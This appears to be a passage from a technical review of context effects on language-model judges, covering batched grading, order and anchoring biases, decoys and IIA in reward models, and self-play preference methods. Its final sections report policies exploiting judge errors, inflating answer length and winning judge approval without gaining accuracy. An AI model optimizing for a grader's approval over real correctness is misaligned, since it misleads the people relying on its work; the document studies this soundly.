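Context can also affect a judge that is asked to grade items rather than compare them. Developers often put many comments, essays or answers in one prompt and ask for a separate grade for each, which saves money because the prompt includes the instructions only once. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an annotation study in which batches of 25 to 100 items cut token costs by more than 80% and accuracy by less than two points. Because the items in such a batch are not ranked against each other, the grade of one should not depend on the others.

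Xie and Alanwar tested this on 2,000 items for each of three tasks: rating the harm in social media comments, marking short answers to science questions, and predicting a reviewer's star rating from the review. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters graded every item alone, then graded all the items three more times in batches of 25, randomly regrouped each time. Four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters repeated the first two tasks. The researchers converted each grade into a yes/no decision, such as whether a science answer is fully correct. They turned off random sampling, so any change in a decision had to come from the prompt or from tiny numerical differences in the computation.

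| What changed | Smaller models, harm and science | Larger models, harm and science | Smaller models, stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random batches | 11–22% of decisions | 6–15% | 2.9–3.9% |
| Renamed item labels or reworded instructions, whichever mattered more | 4.2–8.4% | 1.8–5.5% | 1.3–2.2% |

Numerical differences alone changed at most 2.1% of the smaller models' decisions. One of those models marked a correct science answer as correct when grading it on its own, as partly correct in two batches and as correct again in a third, each time with a probability of at least 85%. Star ratings changed least because the task is easy and few reviews are close to the boundary between three and four stars. Smaller batches helped only a little. With five items per prompt, 9 to 16% of decisions on harm and science still differed from the models' decisions on single items.

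Jev, the commercial model from the labelling study, answers separately for each item, but 9 to 11% of its decisions still changed when Xie and Alanwar gave it 16 Chinese comments per request instead of one. Less than 2% changed when they repeated the same batches. Other questions in the same call had barely affected Jev's answers in the labelling study. The effect was probably larger here because Jev read all 16 comments as shared text.

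### Separating order, position and neighbours

A new random batch changes three things at once: which 24 neighbours an item has, the order of those neighbours, and the item's own position in the list. Xie and Alanwar separated them by regrading each batch with only some of these changed. The results for one model, Qwen3-8B, on harm were:

| What changed | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Order of the neighbours | 9.3% |
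| Order and the item's position | 12.8% |
| Order and the neighbours themselves | 13.0% |
| All three | 14.9% |

Shuffling a batch changes everything except the neighbours, so new neighbours account for the 2.1 points between 12.8% and 14.9%, or about 14% of all the changed decisions. By the same reasoning, a new position adds 1.9 points. Most of the rest comes from order. The 9.3% figure slightly understates the effect of order because the researchers measured it at only five positions, including the first, where decisions change least.

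Subtracting these percentages works because they are proportional to variances. If an item gets a yes in a share p of all possible contexts, the variance of its decision is p(1 − p), which is half the chance that its decisions in two random contexts differ. Order, position and neighbours vary independently in a random batch, so the variance splits into a part for each of them and parts for their combinations. The subtraction isolates the average effect of a set of neighbours over all orders and positions.

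The number of changed decisions also depends on how many items are borderline. To allow for this, Xie and Alanwar assume that each item has a hidden score, which the context raises or lowers, and that the decision is yes when the score passes a threshold. On harm and science answers, context accounted for 6 to 24% of the variance in the smaller models' scores. In a follow-up that graded each batch in nine orders, the neighbours alone accounted for 11 to 22% of that share, or roughly 1 to 5% of the total variance.

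Of the three effects, the effect of the neighbours is closest to a choice-set effect, because only changing the neighbours changes the set of items the judge sees. Any decoy effect would have to show up here, since a decoy works by being present. But the neighbours were random items, not ones chosen to be worse than a particular target, and the judge was not choosing among them. The result shows that an item's grade depends on the other items in the prompt, but it doesn't show that an inferior item raises the grade of a similar but better one.

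The evidence for the neighbours' effect is also weaker than the evidence for the effect of batching as a whole. The neighbours' effect passed a test that the researchers had fixed in advance, but the test gave too much weight to the first position, and the result was borderline once the weights were corrected. The follow-up, which used nine orders, is more convincing because it found an effect of neighbours in all ten combinations of model and task.

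### Why accuracy barely moves

Xie and Alanwar measured agreement with human labels by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher grade than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. For the smaller models, batching changed AUROC on harm and science answers by −0.033 to +0.010, small enough that a developer who checked only AUROC would probably approve batching.

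Part of the explanation is that two gradings can be equally accurate but wrong on different items. For example, if each gets 25% of decisions wrong, and 18% are wrong in both, then 7% are wrong only in the first and 7% only in the second, so the gradings disagree on 14% of items.

The hidden scores supply the rest. Let D be the share of their variance that comes from context. When the threshold is at the median score and D is small, two random contexts give different decisions with probability

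P(different decisions) ≈ √(2D) / π.

A context that contributes 1% of the variance changes 4.5% of decisions, and one that contributes 10% changes 14.4%. The share of changed decisions grows roughly with the square root of D because decisions change only for items close to the threshold, and the width of that zone grows with the standard deviation of the shift, not its variance. The loss of AUROC is instead proportional to D. In the same model, a context that contributes 10% of the variance within each group, positive and negative items, lowers an AUROC of 0.80 only to 0.79 but changes up to 14% of decisions.

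A shift that affects all items alike also leaves AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on how the items are ranked by score. Gemma 4, one of the smaller models, flagged 49% of comments as harmful when it graded them one at a time and 31% when it graded them in batches, yet its AUROC rose slightly.

### What voting can remove

A common remedy is to grade each batch in several orders and take a majority vote. With nine orders, an item's grades in two batches with different neighbours still differed 52 to 60% as often as they did before voting. One reason is that reordering a batch doesn't change which neighbours an item has. If they tend to raise its score, they do so across all nine votes, and adding more votes doesn't remove the effect.

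Majority voting also reduces disagreements slowly. Xie and Alanwar's model predicts that 42 to 45% of them would remain after nine orders even if neighbours had no effect. It predicts that two batches would still disagree on 4.5 to 8.9% of items with an unlimited number of orders, and only these remaining disagreements are due to the neighbours alone.

Taking a majority vote over batches with different neighbours also averages out the neighbours' influence. After fifteen such batches, the majority still differed from the single-item decision for 12.6% of items, compared with 16.0% for one batch, so batching shifts some grades consistently. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the batch majority matched the human label more often than the single-item decision did where the two disagreed, so the shift is not always for the worse.

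### Earlier verdicts and contrast

When a model grades many items in one prompt, both the texts of the other items and the grades it has already written can affect its next decision. Xie and Alanwar tested both influences by stopping a model just before it graded an item and editing what came before. Replacing the earlier grades with those from another batch changed 7 to 23% of decisions on harm and science answers, and replacing the other items' texts changed 9 to 26%.

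*Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026) measured the direction of this influence. Three commercial models accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted a proposal 73.0% of the time after a rejection and 66.6% after an acceptance. This looks like a contrast effect, in which an item seems better after a bad one and worse after a good one.

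Some of that 6.4-point gap may arise because each batch contained every proposal once, so the proposals remaining after an acceptance were slightly weaker on average. If Gemini had given each proposal the same verdict every time, this alone would have produced a gap of 1/29, or 3.4 points. But Li and Ding also fitted a model that accounts for each proposal's quality and the judge's overall strictness in each batch. For all three judges, an acceptance still lowered the chance of another. In the fit for Claude Haiku 4.5, a proposal with a 50% chance of acceptance after a rejection has a 26% chance after an acceptance, all else equal.

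A long one-sided history can have the opposite effect. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had twelve models make yes/no judgments about code, comments and meals after 5 to 50 earlier exchanges. When most of the earlier answers were yes, the models answered yes about five percentage points more often than with no history. The effect of mostly negative histories is unclear. Temkit writes that they pushed models toward no, but the formula for the reported score implies the reverse, and in a separate test on code both kinds of history made yes more likely. Earlier exchanges swayed the models most on items they were already uncertain about, as one would expect if context matters mainly near a threshold.

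### Anchoring on an earlier score

A judge may also see someone else's grade for the same item, for instance when a system revises an answer and resubmits it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a supposed earlier score, drawn at random from below the pass mark. Scores fell for seven of the eight models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average score fell by 0.71 points, and the share of its scores that reached the pass mark fell by 22 percentage points.

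Anchoring usually means that an estimate moves toward a number the judge has seen. Here, knowing that the text had failed before may have mattered more than the number itself. In a closer look at GPT-4.1 on one piece of creative writing, an earlier score of 1.0 lowered the new score about as much as one of 3.9. But on a summary, a higher earlier score led to a higher new one. The experiment had no passing earlier scores, so it could not show whether a good grade raises the next one. It is also not irrational to give weight to an earlier grade, since the judge could not have known that it was random.

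Showing a model an earlier judgment does harm if the model is supposed to catch mistakes in that judgment. Kapetanovic and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 222 marketing messages that another model had misclassified. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of them when it did not see the wrong label and 11.3% when it did. For other messages, the researchers deliberately supplied a wrong label, and GPT-4.1 adopted it in 10% of the cases it had otherwise got right. A warning to ignore the earlier label eliminated the average loss of accuracy on those messages. But a similar warning did not help when GPT-4.1 scored a summary, and telling it to reason step by step made the drop in score larger.

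### How these effects differ from decoys

In the burn example, suppose the judge grades the answers one at a time and the inferior answer D comes immediately before A. Contrast would raise A's grade, but it would raise B's just as readily if B came next instead. An attraction effect would favour A wherever D appeared in the list, and a compromise effect also depends on the answers' qualities rather than their order. Anchoring requires only an earlier score for the same answer.

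Random ordering therefore spreads contrast over all the answers but leaves attraction and compromise in place. Li and Ding prove that, under their model, averaging verdicts over enough random orders identifies the best item if its lead is large enough. Averages are less reliable for comparing two groups, such as the outputs of two chatbots. In a simulation where both groups had the same average quality but one varied more, the more varied group had the better average verdict 98% of the time after 150 batches. The main cause is the S-shaped curve that turns quality into an acceptance rate, rather than contrast, so grading the items separately would not fix it.

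### From batches to training data

When a model judge chooses training pairs, its order effects can carry over to the model trained on them. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, had models score several answers to a prompt together and used the scores to pick a preferred and a rejected answer. When they shuffled the answers, the pair picked by an untuned 4-billion-parameter model changed 88% of the time. Picking two answers at random from only four would change the pair 92% of the time. GPT-5.4's pair changed 49% of the time, or 85% if list order decided ties. Training the small model to give the same scores in every order reduced its rate to 66%. Shuffling changes only the order of the answers, so these figures don't measure decoy effects.

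Some evidence suggests that batching weakens training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained small models on rewards from a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria, either one criterion per call or all together. Checking them together made the judge less accurate in seven of eight settings. It also gave more answers identical rewards, which left the models less to learn from. Models trained on these rewards scored lower in 10 of 16 comparisons, often by small margins. Each prompt covered only one answer, so one answer could not influence another's grade.

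### The cost of one item per prompt

Grading each item in its own prompt removes the influence of neighbours, order and position completely. It used to be expensive because the judge had to process the instructions again for every item. Many providers now store the processed instructions, called a cached prefix, and charge less to reuse them. Suppose the instructions have S tokens, each item has L, a batch holds k items, and cached tokens cost a fraction c of the normal price. Xie and Alanwar give the input cost per item as

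- cS + L for one item per prompt with a cached prefix,
- S/k + L for a batch without one,
- cS/k + L for a batch with one.

With 1,000 tokens of instructions, batches of 25 and cached tokens at a tenth of the price, the costs in full-price tokens per item are:

| Method | 100-token item | 1,000-token item |
|---|---|---|
| One per prompt, no cache | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| One per prompt, cached | 200 | 1,100 |
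| Batch, no cache | 140 | 1,040 |
| Batch, cached | 104 | 1,004 |

For short comments, separate prompts cost nearly twice as much as cached batches. For long chatbot answers, they cost only about 10% more, a modest price for grades that don't depend on the other items in a batch. These figures exclude the judge's output and the cost of storing the prefix. Caching also requires the instructions to come before the item, and some providers cache only prefixes above a minimum length, which ranges from 512 to 4,096 tokens.

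Grading items separately can lose some useful information. On the harm task, the larger models agreed more with human labels when they graded comments in batches, partly because they gave many comments the same grade when grading them one at a time. Most of that advantage disappeared when Xie and Alanwar replaced the single grade the model wrote with an average of the possible grades, weighted by the model's probabilities.

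Collecting preference data often requires a judge to compare answers to the same question, so those answers have to share a prompt. Developers can put each comparison in its own prompt to keep out unrelated items and earlier verdicts. But if a comparison includes three answers, the judge still sees the third while deciding between the other two.

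## Reward models trained on choices among four answers

A third answer can mislead training even when it doesn't change any judge's preferences. This happens because the formula that turns choices into scores assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three guesses at a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". If half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, they split evenly between "dog" and "cat". When "feline" is added, dog lovers still choose "dog", but cat lovers choose between "cat" and "feline" at random.

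| | Dog | Cat | Feline |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people choose | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| What equal scores predict under IIA | 33% | 33% | 33% |

A reward model that assumes IIA can match the first row only by scoring "dog" 0.69 points (ln 2) above "cat", even though people like the two animals equally.

### Three near-copies against one rival

The same arithmetic can put the less popular answer on top. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer detailed answers and 40% prefer short ones, and each annotator picks the best of four answers, three of them detailed near-copies and one short. The 60% split evenly over the near-copies, so each gets 20% of the choices and the short answer gets 40%. The fitted scores then satisfy

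r(short) − r(detailed) = ln(0.40 / 0.20) = 0.69.

If the same annotators compare one detailed answer with one short one, the difference is ln(0.40 / 0.60) = −0.41, which puts the two answers in the right order.

Tuning the policy magnifies the mistake. The policy that best meets the usual training objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), up to a common factor, where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With β = 0.1, a reward lead of 0.69 multiplies the short answer's probability relative to a detailed one by about 1,000.

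Xu and colleagues tested the reward-model step with the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 usually gave a brief no, while GPT-4 added some information about him. One training set had 800 pairs of answers, one from each model. The other had 800 groups of four, one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators. Its instructions called for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time, and it chose a GPT-4 answer in about 70% of cases in both formats.

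The reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70% of new pairs and almost always scored GPT-4's answer higher. The one trained on groups of four was right less than half the time and tended to score GPT-3.5's answer higher.

A 70% majority preferring GPT-4 was too small for its three near-identical answers to score higher than the single GPT-3.5 answer. If a share p of annotators prefers the type with k near-copies, each copy gets p/k of the choices and the single rival gets 1 − p. The rival scores higher whenever p is below k/(k + 1), which is 75% for three copies. At 70%, each GPT-4 answer gets about 23% of the choices and the GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%.

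The experiment shows that the reversal can occur in a real reward model, but not how common it is. The researchers chose the three-to-one mix, used simulated annotators and presented results for a single question, though they report that other prompts behaved similarly. They also did not train a chatbot on these rewards.

They did train policies in a simpler simulation with two artificial types of message. The starting policy wrote one type 80% of the time, and 60% of people preferred that type. The choice sets contained only the policy's own messages. With two messages per set, training led the policy to write the type the majority preferred. With larger sets, it ended up writing the other type almost every time.

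According to Xu and colleagues' proof, a type gets the higher score only if, in sets that contain both types, people choose it more often than its average share of the places. In this simulation, the majority's type fills about 66% of the places in mixed sets of four, so being chosen 60% of the time is not enough. A mixed pair always has one message of each type, so the threshold is 50% and the majority's type gets the higher score.

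A policy therefore can't exploit vote splitting by repeating its favoured answer, because the near-copies take votes from one another and help the rival answer. The policy would gain only if rival answers had near-copies.

### Whether pairs solve the problem

Comparing answers in pairs prevents vote splitting in the standard method and in direct preference optimization, but not in inclusive learning, which Xu and colleagues also examine. Inclusive learning uses the policy's own probability for an answer as its score. If 60% of people prefer any type 1 answer to any type 2 answer, the method trains the policy to make each type 1 answer 1.5 times as likely as each type 2 answer. With 10 possible type 1 answers and 100 type 2 answers, the policy gives a type 1 answer only 15/(15 + 100), or 13%, of the time. The researchers expect this to favour long answers, because there are more ways to phrase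 a long answer than a short one.

They also suggest converting a choice among several answers into pairwise choices, but warn that this may have other flaws. Whether it works depends on what the annotator reported. If the developer knows only the winner and records it as beating each of the other three, the short answer in the 60/40 example beats a given near-copy in 40% of the groups and loses to it in 20%, so it still leads by 0.69. If annotators rank all four answers, the 60% place every near-copy above the short answer, and each copy beats it by 60 to 40. The full rankings collected for InstructGPT therefore avoid vote splitting.

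Near-copies can also distort a reward model that learns only from pairs. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a Bradley-Terry reward model that can give each answer any score ranks answers by their average win rate against the other answers in the data, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. Adding a near-copy of one answer gives comparisons with that answer more weight in every answer's average.

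Suppose people compare descriptions of Paris that focus on romance, art or food. They prefer romance to art 55% of the time and art to food 58% of the time, but split evenly between romance and food.

| Average win rate against the others | Romance | Art |
|---|---|---|
| One description of each kind | 52.5% | 51.5% |
| With a second, nearly identical food description | 51.7% | 53.7% |

The extra food description puts art ahead of romance, although nobody has changed their mind about any pair.

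Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that standard reward learning has this weakness, and they illustrate it with the prompt "Describe Paris". They used GPT-4o-mini to write the descriptions and to simulate three types of annotator who valued food, art and romance differently. Descriptions of romance got the highest average reward with the original data, but descriptions of art got the highest after the researchers added near-copies.

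Their remedy weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Near-copies split one region of that space, and so split its weight. With these weights, adding near-copies hardly changed the average rewards for the three topics. Procaccia and colleagues note that real answers to such a prompt may fall into less distinct categories. The weights also depend on how the developer measures the distance between texts.

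The guarantee covers near-copies that judges value about equally, but not decoys, such as a damaged copy that everybody recognizes as worse.

### Two meanings of IIA

In Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, an inferior option reverses the result of training on pairs. They simulated five voters with fixed rankings of three colours:

| Rank | Two voters | Three voters |
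|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | blue |
| 2 | green | red |
| 3 | blue | green |

Blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, but red beats green by five to zero. Across all three contests, red gets seven votes, blue six and green two, so red has the highest average vote share. If the three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores give red a 58% chance of beating blue, although only 40% of the voters prefer red to blue.

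The researchers fine-tuned a small language model, Gemma 2, on 2,048 simulated comparisons. With only red and blue available, standard training produced a policy that nearly always answered "blue", but with green added, the policy nearly always answered "red".

Green resembles a decoy in head-to-head comparisons, because red always beats it and blue beats it only 60% of the time. But no voter saw all three colours at once. If each voter had picked a favourite from the three, blue would still have beaten red by three to two. The reversal comes entirely from how training averages the comparisons.

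Maura-Rivero and colleagues conclude that standard training violates IIA, whereas Xu and colleagues criticize it for assuming IIA. Both are right, because the name covers two conditions:

- The condition used so far, which comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce, concerns choices. A standard reward model always predicts choices that satisfy it, whether or not real choices do.
- The economist Kenneth Arrow's condition concerns the method that combines people's preferences. Whether the method favours A or B must depend only on how people rank those two. Standard training violates this condition in the colour example, because comparisons with green change the order of red and blue.

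A method that satisfies Arrow's condition therefore doesn't show that judges satisfy Luce's.

### Maximal lotteries

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose training the policy toward a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities p over the answers that no other set q can beat on average. Write P(x beats y) for the share of people who prefer x to y, counting a tie as half. Then for every q,

Σ p(x) q(y) P(x beats y) ≥ 1/2,

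where the sum runs over all pairs of answers x and y.

If one answer beats every other by a majority, the maximal lottery gives it all the probability. In the colour example that answer is blue, with or without green. The researchers trained a second copy of Gemma 2 by self-play, a method designed to find the Nash equilibrium of a contest between policies. Here that equilibrium is the maximal lottery. The model answered "blue" nearly every time in both cases. When the voters' preferences formed a cycle, it gave each colour about a third of the time, while the model with standard training settled on one colour.

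Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies, even extremely close ones, can change a maximal lottery, although exact copies cannot. Suppose 50.1% of people prefer B to A, so the lottery always picks B. If we then add A′, a near-copy of A, and 50.1% prefer A′ to B while 50.1% prefer A to A′, the three answers form a cycle with equal margins. B's probability drops from 100% to one third. This would matter little to users, who are almost evenly divided on every pair, but the output still depends on which near-copies are available.

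A maximal lottery does not protect against decoys that change a judge's pairwise verdicts, because it takes P(A beats B) as given. If a decoy turns a narrow majority for B into one for A, as in the earlier example, the lottery switches from B to A. It aggregates the recorded verdicts correctly, but they include the decoy's effect. A penalty for moving away from the starting model would make the change less abrupt but would not remove the error.

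Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend randomizing the order of the two answers to reduce position bias, but that leaves decoy effects in place. Their colour experiment used fixed voter rankings, so it did not test for decoy effects.

### Putting context into the choice model

Another approach is to estimate how the options affect one another. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, introduce a context-dependent utility model in which every other option z in the choice set S raises or lowers the score of option x by an amount u(x, z):

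score(x | S) = sum of u(x, z) over all z in S other than x.

These scores become choice probabilities in the same way as an ordinary reward model's scores.

In the burn example, judges split evenly between A and B, but chose A over B by 57 to 40 when the decoy D was present. The model reproduces this if u(A, B) equals u(B, A) and

u(A, D) − u(B, D) = ln(57/40) = 0.35.

Unlike an ordinary reward model, the context-dependent model attributes the 0.35 to D's presence rather than to A's quality, so it can still predict an even split when D is absent.

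Pairwise data alone can't reveal these effects. A choice between A and B depends only on u(A, B) − u(B, A), so adding the same number to both terms leaves that prediction unchanged, but it can change the model's predictions for sets of three. Seshadri and colleagues prove that choice sets of a single size never determine the model. Data on every possible set of two different sizes is enough, provided at least one of those sizes is neither two nor the total number of options. With five answers, for example, every pair and every group of three would be enough.

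Fitting the full model takes a lot of data because, for 100 answers, it has 9,899 free parameters, compared with 99 for a model that assumes IIA. Seshadri and colleagues also offer a smaller version that describes each answer with two short lists of numbers, one for how other answers affect it and one for how it affects them. With two numbers in each list, the model has 400 parameters for 100 answers. But the answers must still appear repeatedly in different sets, and a chatbot's answer often appears in just one comparison.

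Zhang and colleagues' DeepHalo model could help with this because it can use the features of each option. A developer could describe each answer by its length, its accuracy and a numerical summary of its text, and the model could then apply what it learned to new answers. The method estimates D's effect by comparing the predicted log-odds of A over B with and without D. The number of layers in the network limits how many options can interact at once. Allowing other options to act singly or in pairs is enough to represent decoy and compromise effects, and in data on shopping trips around San Francisco it fitted almost as well as allowing every possible interaction.

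Zhang and colleagues tested DeepHalo on travel, hotel and synthetic data, not on AI answers. The gain from modelling context was modest in the largest dataset, which had 275,609 hotel choices. On new searches, DeepHalo gave the chosen hotel a probability of about 8.0% (geometric mean), compared with 7.6% for a neural network that ignored context. Some of that difference may come from the design of the networks.

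A better fit also doesn't show that any one judge is sensitive to context. In pooled choices from dog lovers and cat lovers, adding "feline" would appear to lower the score of "cat" relative to "dog", even though each person's preferences are fixed. Checking regularity could distinguish varied tastes from a decoy effect, but it requires choices from both the smaller and the larger set, made by the same judges or by randomly assigned groups.

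## Self-play training against a language-model judge

Self-play preference optimization rewards an answer for beating other answers from the same policy. The reward therefore depends on the policy's other answers, unlike an ordinary reward model's score. This could give the policy enough influence over the comparisons to exploit a decoy effect.

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduced one such method, SPO. It starts from a preference function, P(y beats y'), which is the probability that the judge prefers answer y to answer y' for a given prompt. For any two answers,

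P(y beats y') + P(y' beats y) = 1.

Answers don't need scores of their own, so the function, unlike a reward model, can represent preference cycles.

### The game and the update

Suppose two policies, π and π', each write an answer to the same prompt, and the judge picks the winner. The win rate of π is

P(π beats π') = average of P(y beats y') over answers y from π and y' from π'.

This is a zero-sum game, since one policy's gain is the other's loss. A minimax winner is a policy whose lowest win rate against any opponent is as high as possible. Both players have the same options, so no policy beats a minimax winner more than half the time. A minimax winner is also called a maximal lottery. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

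The usual way to find an equilibrium is to train two models against each other. Swamy and colleagues show that one is enough. If two identical players face a symmetric game and follow the same update rule, they stay identical, so a single policy can play against itself. In round t, the reward of an answer is its average win rate against the policy's current answers:

r_t(y) = average of P(y beats y') over answers y' from π_t.

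The update then multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows with its reward,

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · e^(η r_t(y)),

where η sets the size of the step. A developer can approximate the reward by sampling several answers to a prompt, having the judge compare them in pairs, and counting the share of the others that each answer beats.

In the burn example, suppose the judge has the win rates predicted earlier from the phone-plan formula. A beats D 91% of the time, B beats D 70% of the time, and A and B are even. With η = 1, one update gives:

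| Answer | Share of the policy's answers | Reward | Share after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.582 | 43.1% |
| B | 40% | 0.540 | 41.3% |
| D | 20% | 0.256 | 15.6% |

A moves ahead of B because it beats D more often. As with a fixed reference answer, this is not a context effect, since every verdict compares only two answers. This advantage shrinks as D's share falls. Once D is gone, A and B earn equal rewards, and A keeps whatever lead it has built.

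### What the theory guarantees

Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of all the policies produced during training approaches a minimax winner. The argument relies on update rules with low regret. Regret is the extra reward that the best fixed policy would have earned against the same sequence of opponents. If it totals R after T rounds, the proof comes down to three steps:

1. In every round the policy plays itself, so it wins exactly half the time.
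2. No fixed policy q could therefore have averaged a win rate above 1/2 + R/T against the opponents π₁ to π_T.
3. Because P never changes, q's average win rate against those opponents equals its win rate against their average. So no policy beats the average policy more than 1/2 + R/T of the time.

With standard update rules, R grows roughly as the square root of T, so the excess R/T shrinks toward zero. It shrinks faster if one answer clearly beats all the others.

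This argument holds even if the judge has no consistent ranking. In a test with three simulated groups of voters whose combined preferences formed a cycle, SPO came close to the exact minimax winner, while a policy trained with a reward model typically settled on a single option.

Random errors don't change the solution either, as long as they reverse fewer than half the verdicts, because they move every win rate toward 50% by the same proportion. But they can slow learning. When Swamy and colleagues reversed some preferences in simulated movement tasks, SPO did about as well as a reward model on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. The reward model probably did better on those because it averages errors over many comparisons. They did not test SPO on language models.

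Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, prove a stronger result for a related algorithm. Random noise in the updates leaves the final policy at a distance from the equilibrium proportional to the noise's variance, but does not slow convergence. The result does not cover decoy effects, which are systematic rather than random.

### Nash learning and its successors

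A developer who wants to deploy one chatbot has little use for an average over every policy in a training run, but the latest policy may keep circling the equilibrium without reaching it. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) address this in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* with an algorithm called Nash-MD, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model and trains it against a mixture of itself and that model. They prove that the latest policy then approaches the equilibrium of the penalized game, with its distance falling in inverse proportion to the number of training steps. In a summarization test, a policy trained against a mixture with one-eighth of its weight on the starting model beat a plain self-play policy in 59% of comparisons.

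*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) introduces DNO, a more efficient method with the same goal as SPO. DNO collects a large batch of answers from the current policy, pairs better answers with worse ones, and trains on those pairs before collecting the next batch. In practice, it is close to repeated direct preference optimization.

In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) study when plain self-play is stable. They prove that the latest policy converges if the penalty for moving away from the starting model is strong enough. In a small simulation, plain self-play did not improve steadily. Their remedy, Nash Prox, adds a second penalty, for moving away from a slowly updated copy of the policy. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with each method, and a larger model judged the Nash Prox version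 better in 56% of comparisons.

### Win rates that change with the policy

All these methods assume that P is fixed for each pair of answers. Munos and colleagues state explicitly that P depends on the prompt and the two answers, not on how the answers were chosen. They present this as an advantage over reward models, whose scores depend on which answers were in the training data.

The assumption is safe when P is a trained model that reads only two answers, as in the experiments on Nash-MD and Nash Prox. P may have learned a decoy effect from its training data, but the policy can't strengthen that effect by writing more decoys.

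It fails when a judge sees a larger set S drawn from the policy and its verdicts depend on that set. The win rate between two answers in round t is then

P_t(y beats y') = average of P(y beats y' | S) over the sets S that π_t produces.

Take the earlier case in which judges prefer B to A by 51 to 49, and a decoy moves three points from B to A. Suppose the judge sees A, B and one further answer from the policy. If that answer is D with probability d, and other third answers have no effect, then

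P_t(A beats B) = 0.49 + 0.03d.

A beats B in most comparisons if the third answer is D more than a third of the time, and B wins most of them if it is D less often. The payoff between A and B therefore depends on how often the policy writes D.

The first two steps of the proof still hold after this change. The policy still wins half its games against itself, and a low-regret update still does nearly as well as the best fixed policy would have done on the same verdicts. The third step fails because it needs a single P to convert q's results over many rounds into a win rate against the average policy, and there is no longer a single P. The comparison with q is also less meaningful, because it uses the verdicts from the actual training run, whereas playing q throughout would have shown the judge different sets and led to different verdicts.

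Training can still succeed without the guarantee. In this example, D loses to both A and B, so the update would gradually remove it and B would regain its majority. But practical runs may last only a few rounds, and a developer who stopped early could deploy a policy that still favours A.

### Six answers in one prompt

DNO shows how a practical shortcut can break the assumption. In the theory, the judge compares two answers, but in the experiments Rosset and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo score six answers side by side in one prompt, five from the policy and one that GPT-4-Turbo had written earlier as a "teacher". They did this to save money, since judging six answers in pairs would have taken 15 comparisons. Even so, scoring cost about $34,000 per round in their largest experiment.

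Rosset and colleagues noticed that the teacher's scores fell as the policy improved, and did not know whether this was a harmless side effect or a deeper problem. Each round used new prompts, so harder prompts could explain the decline. But they also ran a restricted version of DNO, which trained only on pairs in which the teacher's answer was better, and a comparison of the two runs is more informative:

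| Round | Teacher's score, full DNO | Teacher's score, restricted DNO | Policy's average length, full DNO | Policy's average length, restricted DNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.99 | 4.99 | 162 words | 162 words |
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.77 | 671 words | 359 words |
| 2 | 4.59 | 4.87 | 361 words | 256 words |

Both runs used the same number of prompts in each round, which suggests that they used the same prompts. If so, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same teacher answers lower scores when they appeared beside the longer answers from full DNO. With nearly 20,000 prompts per round, chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.15 to 0.28 points, though the judge may have changed between the runs. The averages also don't show whether the order of any two answers reversed, so the gap may be evidence that scores depend on neighbouring answers, but it isn't evidence of a decoy effect.

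The jump from 162 to 671 words is a more obvious warning. Rosset and colleagues describe it as effort wasted on a spurious signal. Over three rounds, the policy's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo rose from 7% to 25%, again judged by a version of GPT-4-Turbo. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell from 64% to 54% over the same period, although scores on several other tests rose.

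### More convincing wrong answers

Maths problems have known answers, so researchers can measure a judge's approval separately from correctness. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used GSM8K to test whether a model trained on its own judgments would learn to solve more problems or just to win more approval. In each iteration, a Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, and the same model then judged them. Direct preference optimization updated the policy on pairs in which an accepted answer was preferred to a rejected one. Zhou measured accuracy by matching final answers against the correct ones, which were not used in judging or training.

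The judge read the question and one final answer with its working, and never compared answers. Unlike in SPO, the reward was not a win rate. The experiment therefore tests whether self-play can exploit judge error, but does not directly test context effects.

Self-play training can increase the share of answers that a language-model judge accepts without making the answers more accurate. On the full set of 1,319 test questions, acceptance rose from 72% to 94% for the 4-billion-parameter model, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. In a longer run of five iterations, repeated with three random seeds, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy on 128 held-out questions changed by only +0.024 ± 0.035.

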